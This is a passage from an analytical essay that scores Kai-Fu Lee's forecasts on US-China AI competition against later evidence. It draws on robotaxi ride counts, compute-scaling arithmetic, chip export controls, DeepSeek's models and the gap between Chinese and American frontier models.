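Lee now agrees with part of this. He told the TED AI conference in October 2025 that "the enterprise adoption will clearly be led by the United States," because Chinese companies aren't used to paying for software subscriptions, according to VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment*. He expected Chinese firms to lead in consumer products, where ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would move "a lot faster" than Meta or YouTube. Revenue figures fit his view of business software. American companies have roughly 60% of the world market for AI software and services, according to *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*. Their Chinese rivals deploy AI widely but earn less, and often depend on custom work for particular industries.

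Revenue can understate adoption, however, when the product is free. Chinese companies give away many of their best models as open-weight releases, and Lee said at the same conference that the ten highest-rated open models were all Chinese. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models did. These downloads are a success for Chinese engineering, but they are weaker evidence of diffusion in China, because the people downloading the models may be anywhere and may never put them to work.

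Robots are the best evidence against Ding, who had listed them among the technologies that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half of all those installed worldwide that year. China also has more robots per factory worker than the United States. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI, and Lee conceded in 2021 that the intelligence of those in Chinese factories was "still rather low". But factories that already have robots and people who can maintain them have less to change when better software arrives. Lee also thinks that China leads in affordable humanoid robots, through companies such as Unitree, and that American investors are reluctant to fund rivals.

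China may still win at diffusion because it has cheap models that any firm can adapt, the world's largest manufacturing sector, and a government plan from August 2025 that aims for AI agents and devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027. In a *Financial Times* interview that he republished on NetEase as *金融时报对话李开复*, Lee said the contest was shifting to who could first bring AI into factories and the core work of companies. He advised companies to appoint a chief AI officer and work with firms such as 01.AI, the AI company he founded in 2023, so he has a commercial interest here too.

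A target doesn't show how much adoption has happened, and the evidence so far varies by sector. China looks strong in factories and consumer apps and weak in office software. Ding found roughly the same pattern in older technologies, except that factories were weak then.

Lee's account of what drives Chinese AI companies has hardly changed since the book. "Chinese companies are born to make money," he said in an interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), and he denied that their main aim was to reach human-level AI first. He attributed their open models to market competition and rejected the idea that they were a government scheme to compete with America. He also thought Chinese companies were frugal mainly by inclination, rather than because of American chip restrictions.

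The denial about the government is too simple. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that investors with state ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, although a company can take such money and still make its own decisions. The claim about profit describes a motive more than a result. Lee cites Pinduoduo, Meituan and ByteDance as precedents because people also doubted their business models at first, but all three made their money from consumers. A year earlier, he had said that a substitute for business software subscriptions was "not going to happen in China anytime soon". He also conceded again that the United States was "way ahead" on breakthroughs.

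### Scoring the four waves

The book contains one set of numerical, dated forecasts. Lee divided AI applications into four waves, which he later said began in 1998, 2004, 2011 and 2015 (Lee, 2020, *The Era of AI*). For each wave, he estimated how capability was split between China and the United States in 2018 and how it would be split five years later.

| Wave | Typical uses | US–China split, 2018 | Forecast for 2023 |
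|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Recommending news, videos and products | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| Business AI | Loan decisions, medical diagnosis | 90–10 | 70–30 |
| Perception AI | Face and speech recognition | 40–60 | 20–80 |
| Autonomous AI | Self-driving cars, robots | 90–10 | 50–50 |

Lee predicted the largest change in autonomous AI, and this prediction is the easiest to check because companies that run robotaxis (driverless taxis) publish their ride counts. He expected China to catch up because its regulators and public would be more welcoming of the technology. He told Oster, in *China’s Kai-fu Lee on Why the U.S. Could Fall Behind in AI*, that Americans would get "caught up in the legal and moral ramifications", and that cars on Chinese roads would improve faster because they would have more examples to learn from. McAfee doubted that anyone would get far soon. He said that snow blinded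 the sensors and vandals could fool the software, and the technology seemed to him to be "receding".

In 2023 Waymo, the American leader, gave about 700,000 rides. Its main American rival, Cruise, lost its California permits that October after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The Chinese search company Baidu reported about 3 million rides for the year, which would make the split roughly 20–80 in China's favour. But many of Baidu's cars still had a safety operator on board, even in Wuhan, its main city for driverless service. Counting only rides without an operator would bring the two companies much closer. An even split is one of several fair descriptions of 2023.

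By early 2026 the two companies were easier to compare, because both were reporting driverless rides on a large scale. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 a week. Baidu reported 3.4 million for the last quarter of 2025, or about 260,000 a week. That is a split of about 60–40 in favour of the United States, and including the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide would bring it closer to even. Lee's forecast held up well, and much better than assuming the 90–10 split would last. His explanation held up less well, since American regulators let Waymo expand through several large cities. McAfee was right that driverless taxis would not be common within "a couple of years", but wrong that they were receding.

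The other three forecasts are harder to score. Lee never said what the percentages measure, and counting rides, revenue or accidents per mile would give different answers. If they are the odds of one country leading, no outcome could refute a forecast of 50–50. We can still check which country he put ahead and the direction of change, and for business AI he put the right country ahead, because the United States still leads. Even a correct forecast for perception AI would be little evidence about the role of entrepreneurs, since China's lead in face recognition is largely due to police cameras.

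Lee also gave different forecasts to different audiences. *China poised to leapfrog US in some AI areas* (Jing, 2018) reports him saying in April 2018 that China might pass the United States within five years in every wave except business AI. For autonomous AI, that is a bolder claim than the book's forecast of an even split. NYU Tandon's notice of one of his talks, *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, has China pulling ahead in as few as two years. In Caixin's *Five Ways AI Will Put China Ahead* (2021), he recalled predicting that China would catch up "around 2023" in realizing industrial value, and said this was "coming true".

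*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a Stanford index that combines measures of research, investment and policy, gave the United States a score of 70 and China 40 for 2023. The index does not measure industrial value, so it cannot settle Lee's claim. But it does include private investment in AI, which is relevant to his argument because entrepreneurs need capital. That investment was $67.2 billion in the United States in 2023 and $7.8 billion in China, although Lee had seen Chinese investors move ahead in 2017.

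## How language models and chip export controls bore on the thesis

Lee expected data to decide the contest if no new breakthrough replaced deep learning and if computing power was so plentiful that having more of it gave little advantage. Large language models, which the American company OpenAI brought to wide attention with GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, cast doubt on both conditions. From October 2022, the United States also restricted China's access to the chips needed to build these models.

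### A breakthrough, or deep learning at a larger scale?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It is trained much like the system in Lee's lending example, except that nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is the correct answer. After training on enough text, a single network can translate, write code and answer exam questions, whereas Lee had said that each AI system learns only one task.

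Whether language models count as a new breakthrough depends partly on how the term is defined. They rely on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, which lets a network weigh all the earlier words in a passage when it predicts the next one. Lee came close to calling them a breakthrough in March 2023, when he announced a new venture under the name "Project AI 2.0", five years after saying that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming. But the transformer is still a many-layered network trained on examples, it was public a year before his book, and much of the later progress came from making it bigger.

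Language models weaken the data-advantage thesis whether or not they were a breakthrough. If they were, premise 1 was wrong, and American laboratories led, as Lee had conceded they probably would. If they were deep learning at a larger scale, premise 1 holds but premise 2 is wrong, because the gains came from far more computing power than any firm used in 2018.

Scale explains more of the progress up to about 2023, and this reading is also more favorable to Lee's forecast, because Chinese engineers could copy a known method. In 2023 OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4, the kind of secrecy Lee had feared. But the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model only four months after OpenAI previewed its first one in September 2024.

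### What the models learned from

Language models are first trained on public web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Payment and delivery records are of little use at this stage because they contain almost nothing about grammar, chemistry or programming. The data that Lee thought gave China its advantage therefore mattered little to the most important AI products of the years after the book.

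China had less of the text that mattered for training language models. Chinese makes up about 5% of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers start from, compared with more than 40% for English. By OpenAI's count, English accounted for about 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text and Chinese for 0.1%. Much Chinese writing is also inside apps such as WeChat, where other companies' software cannot collect it.

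This shortage did not stop Chinese developers, who can download English web pages like anyone else and search more widely for Chinese text. DeepSeek reported that the 8.1 trillion tokens used to train its 2024 V2 model included about 12% more Chinese tokens than English ones.

Video may be an exception in Lee's favour. ByteDance and Kuaishou, which run China's largest short-video apps, also make some of the best video-generating models, and their video archives plausibly help. But Google owns YouTube, so China does not obviously have more video data either.

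### What ten times the text costs

Suppose Lee's tenfold advantage had applied to text. Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind's predecessor DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models to learn how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. They used a standard approximation for the compute that training takes:

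$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter needs about two operations to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}$$

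Training a model of Chinchilla's size on ten times as much text would take ten times as many operations, or 5.9 × 10²⁴. But Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer should increase the model and the text in roughly equal proportion. A model with 700 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would need 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many as Chinchilla. More data therefore increases the need for compute, so Lee's premise that a firm needs compute only up to a threshold is wrong, at least for language models.

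Developers no longer follow the 2022 recipe closely. They often train smaller models on far more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run for millions of users. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes training cheaper. Developers now also use models to write some of the training text, called synthetic data.

Reinforcement learning has changed the need for data even more. A model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. DeepSeek trained an experimental model this way in early 2025 without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

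Both methods use compute to produce training data, so a firm with enough chips can make some of the data it lacks. They work best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and developers still pay experts to write problems. Records of how people use chatbots and coding tools are probably useful too, and are the closest modern equivalent of the clicks Lee described. But those records go to the companies with popular AI products, and China's population does not give Chinese firms access to data from ChatGPT's users.

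### Would censorship starve Chinese models?

In a May 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the Yale economist Stephen Roach argued that language models had turned China's data advantage into a dilemma. In his view, China had counted on abundant data and weak privacy protection, but the new models benefited from a free flow of ideas that its leaders would not allow.

Marianne Lu, a Stanford student, replied in the South China Morning Post (*Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*) that censorship mainly constrains public chatbots. She gave the example of a Huawei system that monitors the ropes on mine cars, which produces no political content to censor. She also noted that by July 2023 regulators had dropped several strict provisions on training data and accuracy from their draft rules, and she thought chips and the loss of top researchers to America were greater obstacles.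 The mining example doesn't fully address Roach's point, which was about models that learn from text, but she was right that chips were a greater obstacle than censorship.

Nancy Yu tested the question more directly for the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2024. She gave four Chinese models seven political statements and several open-ended questions and, where possible, compared the version on a Chinese website with a less restricted one available to foreigners. She described two likely methods of censorship: developers train a model to give approved answers, and a filter ends the conversation when a forbidden word appears. Both still let developers train the model on foreign text first. The less restricted version of Alibaba's Qianwen, for example, generated text defending the right to mock national leaders, while the version on the Chinese website generated text denying that free speech was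 a universal value.

Censorship did damage some answers. When asked about the rule of law, the restricted Qianwen produced nonsense, including "the rule of Frosty". But Yu found the best Chinese models close behind ChatGPT on questions that avoided forbidden subjects. Her test was small and relied on her own judgement, but later Chinese models have done well on much larger tests. Censorship limits what Chinese chatbots will tell users, but there is little sign that it has left them short of training text.

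In a June 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that Americans overrated Chinese language models, which depended heavily on foreign research and foreign chips. They were responding to people who opposed AI regulation because it might let China pull ahead. Toner and Ding had co-written the 2018 review of Lee's book. Their description was fair in 2023, but Chinese models improved faster over the next two years than the essay suggested they would. The dependence on foreign chips has lasted longer.

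### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The 2018 reviewers had already pointed out that China's semiconductor fund had invested little of its money. In October 2022, the first broad American export controls stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its best chips to China, and restricted the equipment Chinese factories would need to make equivalents. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips. In October 2023, the US government banned sales of the H800 to China too, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20.

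US export policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Trump administration had halted exports of AI chips to China in April, and it let H20 sales resume three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

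In January 2026 the United States went further and began to consider licences for the H200, a much stronger chip. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Far fewer arrived, partly because Beijing wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and held up imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Nvidia said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no current plans to resume.

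Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, reported in October 2026 that they would get computing power equal to a million H100s this way during the year. A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere that provides "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies, and existing data centres have 90 days to comply. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to only about 760 H100s by the government's measure of chip performance.

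Smuggling is harder to measure, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. They also expect further legislation. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about export policy before a Senate committee on December 3.

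### DeepSeek and Lee's own company

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a Chinese company doing more with fewer chips. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. It put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and American technology shares fell sharply.

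DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula for training compute. The largest Llama 3.1 model, from the American company Meta, had 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than eleven times as many. V3 still did as well or better on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report. The two models learned from nearly the same amount of text, so V3's advantage came from better design.

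DeepSeek itself saw access to chips as a constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that export bans troubled the company more than a lack of money. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, and attributed half of that gap to less efficient use of data. In December 2025 the company wrote that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading American models because it had been trained with less compute.

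Lee ran into the same cost problem at 01.AI. The company bought more than a year's supply of chips ahead of tighter controls, and in November 2023 it released Yi-34B, which briefly led a popular ranking of open models. Yu's test a few months later found Yi's answers to open-ended questions as good as ChatGPT's. But in January 2025 Lee said 01.AI would stop training the largest models, which he thought only big technology companies could afford, and by March it was selling business software built on DeepSeek's models. The decision was sensible and fits Lee's view that Chinese companies do best at applying known methods, but it fits poorly with his second premise, because 01.AI had plenty of skilled engineers and access to the same public text as everyone else.

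### The gap in compute

Huawei makes China's leading alternative to Nvidia's chips, but in small numbers. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia this year. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI calculates that in 2028, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, developers also find the software for Chinese chips unreliable and badly documented, so they prefer Western chips for training.

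Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a single site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much electricity the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site held about 113,000 chips, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

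That comparison covers only two sites, and China may have one or two slightly larger than Horinger. It also leaves out rented and smuggled chips, which are probably a large share of what Chinese companies use. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong alone would have provided about seven times Horinger's computing power.

By older standards, 81,000 H100s is still a substantial amount of compute. If the whole site worked on one model at 40% of its theoretical speed, which is optimistic for Huawei's chips, it could train the hundredfold version of Chinchilla in about three weeks. China has enough compute to train very good models, but less than its companies need to run many experiments at once, train the next generation and serve large numbers of users. Electricity is less of a problem. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) refers to China's huge expansion of power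 supply, though in 2018 many people would have expected the advantage to be data.

### The gap between the best models

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked third in the world on one widely used index. By September it had fallen to ninth as American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

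In the November 2026 interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, Lee estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were six to twelve months behind. He had been more optimistic in March 2025, when he told Reuters that China was about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas. Independent estimates are similar or slightly smaller. In a joint test, the American and British governments found that K3 was about six months behind in cyber capabilities. Chris McGuire, a critic of chip exports to China, estimated the overall gap at six to eight months in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Researchers at DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months in October, according to reporting by The Information that Parekh (2026) summarizes in *AI*.

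These estimates measure different things, and a gap in months doesn't show how hard it would be to close. But none of them shows China ahead, and all of them put it less than a year or so behind.

Part of the explanation is that followers spend less than leaders, because they can skip most of the failed experiments once they know a method works. They can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's model huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. American laboratories and the White House accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a massive scale. The White House also said that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire points out that K3 often identifies itself as Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. This suggests distillation, but K3 could also have learned the name from the many Claude answers on the public web.

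If the accusations are even partly true, some of the most valuable training data for Chinese companies in 2026 came from American AI models. This is nearly the reverse of the advantage Lee described. It also makes China's position less secure, because American companies can restrict access. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. The DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible.

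### The argument for Chinese-language data

The idea of a Chinese data advantage returned in a different form in July 2026. In *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race*, Chen (2026) describes a government effort to build a national supply of Chinese-language data, covering basic text collections, training sets and technical standards. Analysts told her that language data was a "more winnable" area for China than chips. On July 5 the Communist Party newspaper *Guangming Daily* gave the subject a full page.

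Lee's argument was about records of behaviour, which he thought China already had in abundance. The new argument is about Chinese text. Analysts still see problems with its quantity and quality, and the government is paying to create text that the market has not supplied. Lee also thought data would matter because compute was already sufficient, whereas officials now want to invest in data partly because the United States can restrict compute.

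Such an advantage could last if the collections include material that foreign companies cannot get, such as unpublished archives or industrial records. It would help most with Chinese law, medicine, literature and public services. Its value for programming or mathematics is less clear, and American models already handle Chinese well. On a standard set of exam questions in 2023, GPT-4 scored 80.1% in Mandarin, which was below its 85.5% in English but above its predecessor's 70.1% in English. The improvement in the model more than made up for the difference in language, and so far American companies have had more of the compute needed to build better models.
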